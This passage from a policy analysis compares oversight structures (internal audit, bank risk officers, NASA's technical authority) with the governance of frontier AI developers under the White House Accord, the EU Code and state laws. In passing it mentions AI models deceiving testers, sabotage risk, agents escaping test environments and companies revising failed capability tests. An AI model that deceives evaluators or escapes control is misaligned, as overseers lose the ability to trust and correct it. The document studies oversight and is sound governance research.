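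In his earlier paper, Schuett discusses a complaint from other industries that internal auditors intervene too late and side with managers. He replies that this depends on how a company sets up the team and whom it hires. That is true but gives a board little practical help. A board could forbid auditors to hold shares in the company, set their pay itself, and make them wait before taking a job under someone they have audited.

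Even these protections work only if the board is independent. Anthropic's president chairs its board, so auditors there would do better to report to a committee of outside directors.

### Auditors who cannot recognise a bad technical practice

Few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett suggests that companies hire some professional auditors and train them in AI, hire some AI governance experts and train them in auditing, and give both groups AI tools. Gomez and colleagues also suggest bringing in outside specialists.

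These measures should be enough for the hypothetical audit, where a written rule defines a breach. They are less convincing for the checks that Schuett lists. Detecting whether a model is deceiving its testers is a research problem that specialists have not solved, and a training course will not enable an accountant to solve it. AI tools can also accept claims too readily, as METR's investigators found at OpenAI.

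Auditors normally compare what people do with an accepted standard. Schuett admits that AI safety has few settled standards and that methods for auditing it could soon become outdated. Suppose the safety group in the invented company had approved all 11 properly registered models on the basis of one badly designed test. The dates and fingerprints would still match, so the auditor would report that staff had followed the rule, and the directors might feel safer than they were.

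Schuett mentions a related concern that organisations may care more about appearing to have had an outside audit than about what the audit finds. A developer could reduce this risk by having its auditors state which technical judgements they checked and which they accepted from the researchers.

### Whether any developer has such a team

In the 2024 version of his paper, Schuett concluded from public information that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function, though he noted that companies might have undisclosed structures. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that anyone was checking developers' overall governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Even Microsoft's auditors, who have the clearest role in any published framework, may not examine the risks of AI models.

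Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team does part of an internal audit team's job. It tries to show how the company's methods for controlling its models could fail, and in 2025 it reviewed a company report on the risk of sabotage by AI models. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends the team as an example for auditors in a possible government-run AI project, alongside the inspectors general who audit US federal agencies. The team has technical skill that ordinary auditors lack. But testing safety methods is different from checking whether executives followed the rules, and a research team would also need to report directly to the board to count as internal audit in Schuett's sense.

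No frontier developer is confirmed to have since created an internal audit team for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's stock market listing makes it more likely to have an ordinary audit team, as most public companies do, but such teams have traditionally focused on finance. A developer could show that its auditors work on more than finance by publishing who they report to and the parts of their audit plan that cover dangerous capabilities and the internal use of models.

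## Chief risk officers in banks and technical authority at NASA

Nobody can yet show that a risk officer or an auditor makes an AI company safer, because the companies have had such posts for a few years at most and publish little about what went wrong. Banks have a much longer record. Listed American banks describe in their yearly filings who manages their risks, and the financial crisis of 2007–2008 hit them all at about the same time. NASA, the US space agency, provides a different kind of evidence. After it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, it gave engineers outside its flight programmes the power to refuse technical decisions.

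### An index of risk management in 72 banks

A chief risk officer is the executive responsible for identifying and limiting risks across a whole bank. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether banks with powerful risk officers and attentive boards lost less in the crisis. They studied 72 listed companies that held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From filings for 1994 to 2009, they recorded six features of each bank:

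- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether this person was an executive officer
- whether this person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay, without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks

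The economists combined the six features into one index with principal component analysis, a statistical method that sets the weights according to how the features vary together, so they did not have to decide how much each feature mattered.

Pay is a rough measure of power, and banks must disclose it only for their five best-paid executives. If the risk officer was not among them, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed she earned slightly less than the fifth. If a bank had no risk officer, they used the chief financial officer's pay where they could. None of the six features covers who can dismiss the risk officer or whether she can refuse a trade.

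The study's main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which is about 12 or 13 days. Tail risk averaged 4.7% across banks. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had 10.6% lower tail risk during the crisis. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the same difference in the index was associated with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk, depending on the method. For the average bank, 13.2% lower tail risk would mean an average fall of about 4.1% on its worst days instead of 4.7%.

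It is unclear which part of the index matters. When Ellul and Yerramilli examined the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight separately, pay was linked mainly to profits in the crisis. Board oversight was linked to lower tail risk and fewer bad loans. When they compared each bank only with itself in other years, neither part alone was clearly linked to tail risk. A company that copied one feature, such as a well-paid risk officer, could not count on the result found for the whole index.

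### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined independence more directly by looking at whom the risk officer reported to. About one in eight of the 372 American banks in their data had a risk officer on its executive board. Those banks' shares did no better in the crisis than the other banks' shares.

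Detailed information on reporting lines was available for only 85 of the larger banks. The risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 formed a mixed comparison group, and most had no risk officer on the executive board. Shares in the 85 banks lost 26% on average between July 2007 and the end of 2008. After adjusting for differences such as size and capital, the researchers estimated that, compared with the 72 banks, returns were 24 percentage points higher where the risk officer reported to the board and 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive.

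| Study | What differed between banks | Outcome | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Index one standard deviation higher before the crisis | Tail risk, 2007–2008 | 10.6% lower |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Index one standard deviation higher in the previous year | Tail risk, 1995–2010 | 5.4% to 13.2% lower |
| Aebi and colleagues | Risk officer reports to the board (7 banks) | Share return in the crisis | 24 points higher |
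| Aebi and colleagues | Risk officer reports to the chief executive (6 banks) | Share return in the crisis | 28 points lower |
| Aebi and colleagues | Risk officer reports to the board | Return on equity, 2007–2008 | 9.5 points higher |
| Aebi and colleagues | Risk officer reports to the chief executive | Return on equity, 2007–2008 | 16.6 points lower |

Risk committees helped only if they met often. In the main analysis of the 85 banks, having a committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, and each meeting per year with returns about 5 points higher. Taken literally, a committee had to meet seven times a year before its bank did better than one without a committee, and the average was about four meetings.

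Independent directors did not protect banks either, and in some of the analyses banks with more of them had lower returns during the crisis. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to maximise shareholder value, and that the risks banks took to do so turned out badly. A reporting line to the board therefore helps only if the directors want to hear about risk.

### Cause and selection

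Cautious banks may both appoint strong risk officers and avoid dangerous investments. Suppose that ten cautious banks each lose 20% in a crisis and ten bold ones each lose 40%, regardless of whom their risk officers report to. Eight of the cautious banks and two of the bold ones have a risk officer who reports to the board. These ten banks lose 24% on average, and the other ten lose 36%. A researcher who could not observe caution would wrongly attribute the 12-point difference to the reporting line.

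Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of such lasting differences. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks. Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanent culture, but not the effect of a change in the bank's attitude to risk. For example, a new chief executive might strengthen risk management and sell risky assets in the same year.

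To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's later index from how much banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. They reasoned that other banks' reorganisations should not directly affect a bank's own losses years later. The predicted index was still associated with lower tail risk, which is the best evidence here that risk management itself has an effect. But a 1999 law also let banks expand into new kinds of business, and banks of similar size may have responded to it in similar ways. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changing attitudes to risk cannot fully explain their result.

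Aebi and colleagues recorded reporting lines in 2006, so losses in the crisis cannot have caused them, but they found no usable way to rule out hidden differences between the banks. The groups were also small. If one of the seven banks whose risk officer reported to the board had returned 70 points less, the group's average would have dropped by 10 points. Rough 95% intervals calculated from their figures run from 7 to 41 points for the benefit of reporting to the board, and from almost nothing to 55 points for the harm of reporting to the chief executive.

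### Risk officers who encouraged risk

The sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin reached a much less favourable conclusion in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017). Many banks appointed risk officers around the turn of the century, after regulators had introduced policies to control risk-taking. The banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets, then soared. The sociologists argue that the new officers contributed to this because they wanted to maximise profit for a given amount of risk, and derivatives suited that aim.

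According to a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell said that chief risk officers cut the financial cushions that protected banks from losses because they thought large cushions did not serve shareholders. She added that other managers may have become less careful once someone else was responsible for risk. The University of Toronto suggested that the appointments put people inclined to take risks in charge of limiting them.

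This can be reconciled with the more favourable results. Every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a risk officer by 2008, so their results for the crisis mostly compare banks with powerful officers to banks with weak ones. Powerful officers could have kept their banks safer than competitors while the whole industry bought more derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli also found no clear link between their index before the crisis and the amount of derivatives trading during it. A risk officer's aims may matter as much as her rank. An AI company that judged its head of safety by how many launches she made possible would give her aims like those of the risk officers Pernell studied.

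### Influence through daily work with the business

Formal rank also explains little about which risk managers people listen to. Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo followed risk managers at two British banks for five years. Their paper *How do risk managers become influential?* (2014) describes how these managers built personal connections with decision-makers and made tools, such as models and reports, that the business used.

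*How experts gain influence*, a magazine article by Mikes, Hall and Millo, compares the risk groups at two banks it calls Saxon and Anglo. The groups had the same influence on paper, but Saxon's took part in important work throughout the bank, while Anglo's was barely visible outside its own field. The article attributes the difference to four skills, all of which Saxon's group had: finding new uses for their expertise, making tools, working with other departments, and explaining technical matters to decision-makers.

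A risk manager who works this closely with the business may find it hard to reject a deal she helped to shape, since she would be rejecting part of her own work. Managers who help design a risk model can also influence what it shows. Mikes's *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes the choice as one between "compliance champions" and "business partners". Kaplan and Mikes, in *Risk Management*, defend the partnership, arguing that good risk management lets a company take on riskier projects. This benefits a company that judges the risk well, but Pernell and her colleagues blame this view of risk management for the derivatives.

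Banks still disagree about how separate risk management should be from the business units. *Between the lines*, in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that an internal memo at Lloyds announced the loss of 150 risk management jobs amid complaints that the division was a "blocker". Critics pointed to Credit Suisse, which had let its business lines dominate risk management before it lost heavily in the collapse of the investment firm Archegos. Some banks prefer a "1.5 line of defence", in which control specialists work inside the business units. These banks say it helps them respond faster to risk, but supervisors are divided about it, according to Risk.net's *Risk management overhauls juggle speed and independence*. OpenAI made a similar choice in 2026 when it spread the work of its Preparedness team among existing teams.

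### The vacant post at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology start-ups and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, in which it blamed the bank's directors and managers and its own supervisors.

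The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, while interest rates were rising quickly. The vacancy does not explain the failure by itself, because the bank had exceeded its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017, when it did have a risk officer. Filling the post sooner would have helped only if the new officer could have made managers stay within the limits.

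In April 2022, managers at Silicon Valley Bank changed their model's assumption about how long customers would leave their money in the bank. The calculated risk fell, although the bank had the same bonds and the same depositors. The Federal Reserve found little support for the change. An AI developer could do something similar by revising a dangerous-capability test that its model had failed. Whoever checks the result therefore needs a say in how the company measures risk.

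Outside supervisors did not prevent the bank's failure either. In May 2022 they told it to correct serious weaknesses in its board oversight, risk management and internal audit. It still had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed. The Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had not forced it to fix the problems they did find.

### The requests for pictures of Columbia

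NASA's engineers knew their subject far better than most bank directors know theirs. But according to the August 2003 main report of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, an independent panel, the engineers could not get the evidence they needed during Columbia's last flight.

1. On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the left wing.
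2. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. They asked for military equipment to photograph the wing in orbit. The investigators counted three separate requests.
3. Managers did not pursue the requests, partly because they had not come through official channels. They also looked for somebody with a formal requirement for the pictures and found nobody.
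4. The engineers estimated the damage with software designed for much smaller pieces of debris. Their results were uncertain, but managers concluded that the strike did not threaten the flight.
5. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth. The shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

The investigators observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger, whereas NASA normally required proof that it was safe. The engineers needed the pictures to prove the danger. One engineer wrote an email protesting against the decision but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his superiors. Safety staff, who depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding, attended the mission's management meetings and raised no strong objection.

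The programme was also under pressure to finish a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Managers received a screensaver that counted down the days. If they had accepted that foam could destroy a shuttle, they would have had to delay the next flights. Foam had also fallen off on many earlier missions without disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

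Pictures might not have saved the crew. The investigators thought NASA could perhaps have sent another shuttle to rescue them, but at considerable risk. Still, the requests for pictures show that an organisation gains little from its experts if they need the programme's permission to investigate.

### A technical authority with its own budget

The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, staffed by engineers. Its main tasks would be to:

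- set the technical standards for the shuttle
- decide alone on waivers, which let a shuttle fly although something does not meet a standard
- decide which events count as anomalies
- keep the systems for analysing and reporting hazards
- verify independently that the shuttle was ready for launch

The investigators wanted NASA's headquarters to fund the technical authority directly, and they wanted the authority to have no responsibility for cost or schedule. They also wanted NASA's safety office to have independent resources and to control the shuttle program's safety staff.

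The power to define an anomaly could have mattered before Columbia's last flight. In October 2002, foam came loose from the same part of the tank, and the shuttle programme chose not to classify this as an anomaly, which made it easier to keep flying. Researchers at an AI developer have a similar power if they decide whether an agent's escape counts as an incident.

NASA put its chief engineer in charge of the new authority. Under a system it introduced in 2004 and 2005, he gave named experts "warrants" for particular systems or fields of engineering. A warrant holder could refuse a waiver in that area, and the programme manager could not overrule the decision.

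The warrants did not last long. Michael Griffin, who took over NASA in 2005, returned most of this authority to the agency's research and flight centres the following year. Technical authority now runs from the chief engineer through the centre directors and their engineering departments to a chief engineer on each project. Safety and health have parallel lines. This puts the authority closer to the engineers, but the centres also want programmes to bring them work, so a director who refuses too often could worry about losing that work.

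NASA's *Space Flight Program and Project Management Requirements* (2021) keeps the technical authority's funding separate from programme funding. If a project manager and a technical authority disagree, either can take the dispute to the next level of management. The manager may go ahead in the meantime at the project's risk, but must tell the level above. When human safety is at stake, the people who would take the risk must also formally consent to it.

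In June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the accident, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety voted against launching Discovery because foam could still come off part of the tank. Griffin overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and the two officials did not appeal. Discovery returned safely, but that does not prove Griffin was right, since most earlier shuttles had also survived foam strikes. This time, however, the head of the agency heard the objection before the launch and had to take responsibility for rejecting it.

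| Question | Chief risk officer in a bank | Technical authority at NASA since 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the checker? | Varies; in 2006 few risk officers in the sample reported directly to the board | NASA's chief engineer and the centres, not the programme |
| Who funds the function? | The bank | NASA, outside the programme's budget |
| What can it see without permission? | Usually the bank's positions and losses, although traders may know more | Technical evidence, through engineers who work on the project |
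| Can it stop work? | Depends on the bank; Silicon Valley Bank's managers repeatedly exceeded limits | It can withhold agreement, but senior management can overrule it |
| Who keeps the records? | The bank, with checks by auditors and supervisors | Mostly the programmes and centres |

### What AI companies could copy

A developer could give senior researchers outside its model projects their own budget and the power to decide what counts as an incident and when to allow exceptions to the safety rules, as NASA did with its engineers.

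Such researchers would be harder to place in an AI company than engineers are at NASA. The agency has several large centres and many programmes, so an engineer who annoys one programme manager can work for another. A frontier developer may have only one or two leading models at a time, and almost everyone's work contributes to them. Its researchers may also own shares whose value depends on the next release. NASA faces political and schedule pressure, but it does not lose customers to a rival that launches first.

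A developer could also easily adopt NASA's rule on formal dissent. A safety researcher who objected to a training run could take the objection to the next level of authority, and anyone who overruled her would have to sign the decision. NASA's rule that people must consent to the risks they take is much harder to transfer, because astronauts can refuse to fly but nobody can ask for consent from everyone a dangerous AI model might harm.

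Banks have three advantages that an AI developer cannot gain by copying their organisation charts. Government supervisors can examine a bank's books and order changes. Banks have decades of records on loans, trades and failures. They also broadly agree on how to measure many risks, for example by the average loss on the worst days. Silicon Valley Bank had all three advantages and still failed. A risk officer at an AI company has to judge dangers that may never have occurred, using tests whose accuracy is uncertain.

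The lack of loss records also means that a study like Ellul and Yerramilli's may never be possible for AI catastrophes. Suppose that each of twelve developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that none of them causes one in ten years is then about 30%. If better control functions halved the yearly risk, that chance would rise to about 55%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the controls worked.

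Less serious events are more common and could provide better evidence. Developers could record how often agents escape a test environment, how long staff take to notice, and how often managers overrule a reviewer. Researchers could then compare companies whose reviewers report to the board with those whose reviewers report to the head of research. The companies would first have to agree on what counts as an escape, monitor their agents equally closely, and have someone outside the research teams do the counting.

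## Laws and commitments that require separate control functions

Bank supervisors can order a bank to strengthen its risk management. Until recently, no government had much comparable power over AI developers, which designed their own control functions and could change them when they liked. The European Union and some American states have since introduced rules on who should check frontier models. The White House instead obtained a voluntary promise from six companies in September 2026.

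### The four layers of the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page commitment named with the administration's new term for AI. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

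Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the wording. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company will monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
2. **An internal team.** The company will "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
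3. **An outside check.** The company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. **A board committee.** An "independent committee of the board of directors" will receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It will also make sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

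The layers resemble the three lines model with an outside auditor added, but the signatories did not carry over the model's main safeguard. They called the outside auditor and the board committee "independent", but not the internal team. A research division could therefore set up the team and choose its leader. The fourth layer mentions internal auditors, who may be the internal team. If so, the team would report to the board committee, but its members could still depend on the head of research for pay and promotion.

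The outside auditor checks only whether a company's controls operate as the company intended, and controls can pass that test and still be too weak. Before the Hugging Face breach, an auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI was monitoring every model it had chosen to monitor without asking whether it had chosen the right models.

The accord improves on policies that concentrate on releases by covering training as well as deployment. But the signatories gave nobody explicit power to stop a training run. The board committee must make sure the company deals with problems. Depending on how cautious it is, the committee could take that duty as authority to halt work, or it might only ask for a progress report at its next meeting.

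### What the accord leaves undefined

The accord has no legal force. The signatories set no penalties, put no federal agency in charge of compliance and created no certification process, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. They also did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, Business Standard reports. Their wording is inconsistent about how firm the promise is. According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, they wrote that companies "should" put the four layers in place, but ended by declaring that each of them was committed to doing so.

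Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, considers the missing definition of independence the most serious gap. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that two developers could keep the same promise to partner with an outside auditor through assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its monitoring system, give it two weeks and a folder of policies, and keep the report secret. The other might let its outside directors choose the assessors, give them six months with the system logs, and publish what they find. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the wording of the promise plainly leaves independence undefined.

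The board committee's independence is just as unclear. A director who doesn't work at the company may still run one of its important customers, as two of OpenAI's directors do. It is also uncertain which of OpenAI's two boards the accord refers to. At xAI, now part of Musk's company SpaceX, the committee would presumably consist of SpaceX directors.

The companies also did not promise to publish anything. They wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but under the accord the auditors' reports go to a committee of directors, so customers would have to trust the company's own summary.

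### What the companies have done since

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators when they signed the accord, and OpenAI now cites its agreements with four assessors as support for its commitments, according to ITPro.

On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) took from a White House statement:

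| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The order of these steps is a problem because a company could hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards the auditor will apply, and before the committee that should oversee the auditor has met. Management would then probably choose the auditor and agree on the scope of the work. Companies that already have such a committee, including OpenAI and Anthropic, could avoid this by asking it to choose the auditor. CNA reported no date for a first audit report.

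The government's role is still vague. Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under four senior officials, including the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its task as coordinating federal policy and reporting on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which is different from inspecting companies.

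### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk on a large scale. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a way to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security separates oversight from technical work in more detail than the accord does, and divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

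- **Oversight** of how the company assesses and reduces risk. This can go to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee.
- **Ownership** of the risks. This belongs to the executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research or the head of product.
- **Support and monitoring** of the people who own the risks. A chief risk officer could do this.
- **Assurance**, which means telling the board or another independent body whether the whole process is adequate. A head of internal audit could do this, with outside help where appropriate.

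This is the three lines model with the board above it. The Code also contains the rule missing from the accord. A company is assured of meeting this part of the Code if, among other things, the executive responsible for support and monitoring does not also run research or product development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would not qualify while he is also its chief science officer, though the company could give the monitoring role to someone else and treat him as a risk owner.

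A company may organise itself differently if it can show that this suits its structure. The Code also lists internal and external assurance providers only "if available", so a developer without internal auditors is not automatically in breach. Both allowances make sense for a small company, but a large one could use them to keep control functions close to the research division.

Signatories also promise to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a promise might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, but the Code sets no amounts, so people could still disagree about what is enough. Staff who assess risk should have sufficient independence and no incentive to play it down. A company must bring in independent outside evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it has searched and found nobody qualified.

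Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself or through independent experts, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

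The Commission can use these powers for breaches of the Act, but not for breaches of the Code alone. It could not fine a company merely because the head of research was also the risk officer. It would have to show that the company had failed in a legal duty, such as assessing and reducing systemic risk. The poor separation of roles could help explain that failure.

### California's law on frontier developers

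In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of the most powerful models. The next year he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the European threshold. Its strictest requirements apply only to those that also have yearly revenue above $500 million.

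SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation" of its safety processes. The law does not prescribe a governance structure or require a second person to check the chief scientist's decisions, so a developer could comply by writing that its chief scientist reviews all safety decisions.

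The law has more force once the framework exists, because the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow the framework or making a false statement about following it. This gives outsiders a reason to take the published text seriously, but the penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with yearly revenue of $40 billion, the European maximum would be $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times the Californian maximum for a single violation.

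SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A large developer must give them a way to report a danger anonymously and must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Its officers and directors receive the reports at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director accused in the report. Directors would thus hear some bad news without waiting for the chief executive to pass it on, whereas OpenAI's board had to wait in 2022.

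The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can investigate the problem. It does not mention outside assessors, a limit that is relevant to the dismissals at OpenAI. A researcher who tells METR about a failed safeguard would have a weaker claim than one who tells the attorney general, even though METR might understand the problem sooner.

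### State laws on auditors

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, under SB 315. This gives developers more than a year to prepare and gives the state time to work out what auditors should examine. Annual audits may still be too infrequent for models that change so quickly.

In autumn 2026, California adopted laws that create what Crowell & Moring call an AI auditor validation process. This could answer part of Desai's complaint, because a developer would find it harder to pass off an unqualified firm as an auditor. But validation is a weaker check on a particular engagement, since a competent firm with an excellent record can still depend too heavily on one client.

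The next table compares the instruments on the five questions. "Not reported" means that Crowell & Moring's brief account of the audit laws does not cover the point.

| Instrument | Who appoints and removes the checker? | Who funds it? | What can it see? | Can it stop work? | Who keeps the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Partly: the auditor and the board committee must be independent | No answer | Partly: the committee receives reports | No explicit power | No answer |
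| EU Code | Partly: the monitoring executive should not run research or products | The company, which must provide enough resources | Partly: the company must give its risk staff the information they need | Partly: the company may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable | The company, for at least ten years; the Commission can demand them |
| California's SB 53 | No answer | No answer | Partly: directors receive employees' reports | No answer | The company, which may not make false statements about its compliance |
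| California's auditor laws | Partly: a process to validate auditors | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Partly: the auditor must be independent | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The provisions on stopping work are the weakest in the table. Even the EU Code places the duty to stop on the company as a whole, as several developers do in their own frameworks.

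### The case for voluntary commitments

The administration argues that companies should take responsibility for their own technology. Trump praised the signatories for "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks wrote that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump also fears that tighter rules would make the United States lose its lead over China. He has summed up the contest as "Whoever wins AI wins", Business Standard reports.

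A better argument from expertise counts only against detailed rules. As National Law Review observes, developers have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, and a law that prescribed every safeguard could soon be obsolete. A general duty to have controls and let outsiders test them could last longer than a list of approved tests, and a legislature could make that duty compulsory without writing the tests into law.

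Voluntary commitments can also take effect sooner than laws. Under the accord, companies are to hire auditors by the end of 2026, while Illinois will not require an audit until 2028. Commitments without penalties may still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that they can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If an unaudited model caused serious damage, the victims' lawyers could point out that six large developers had called outside audits critical to safety.

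The administration's support for audits is fairly new. Sacks earlier dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", and officials distrusted many of the groups best placed to do the work because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development, according to Eastland. If that distrust lasts, companies may feel pressure to choose auditors acceptable to the White House over those who know most about the models.

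### The case against self-policing

Critics doubt that companies will keep promises that hurt their interests if nobody can enforce them. According to NEPM, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Developers' record supports some of this doubt. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, and xAI weakened its promise of outside testing within months of making it. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from many of the same companies in 2023, and three years later California is suing OpenAI over agents that escaped the company's control.

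Competition makes voluntary audits harder to sustain. A developer that hires a strict auditor may have to delay a launch while a rival with a lenient one goes ahead. The signatories plan to agree on common standards, which would help, but Crowell & Moring warn that cooperation between competitors may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A law that applied to every developer would spread the burden of strict audits without requiring the companies to agree among themselves.

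The more specific complaint is that a company that selects and pays its auditor controls the result. Without asking for a false report, it can choose a firm known to be lenient, leave the riskiest systems out of the contract, or hire a different auditor the following year.

An experiment in pollution auditing supports this. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

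The economists changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much the source of the money alone mattered. It is also much easier to repeat a measurement of chimney smoke than a judgement about whether a model would deceive its users. Still, the experiment suggests that the usual arrangement produces bad reports and that a different one can improve them.

Making audits compulsory would not fix this on its own. The plants in Gujarat were already legally required to have audits. If a developer in Illinois is allowed to choose and pay its own auditor, it will have the same influence over the auditor as it would under the accord. In financial auditing, American law deals with part of the problem by requiring a listed company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, to choose, pay and supervise the auditor. The signatories of the accord could give their new board committees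 the same job without waiting for Congress.

An outside body could go further and assign auditors to developers, with fees paid from a common fund. This would be difficult while so few organisations can assess a frontier model, and some of those already work for several developers. A company could also reasonably object to assessors who had just left a competitor. California's validation process could eventually provide a larger pool of auditors, but the state would still have to decide whether developers may choose their own auditors from it.
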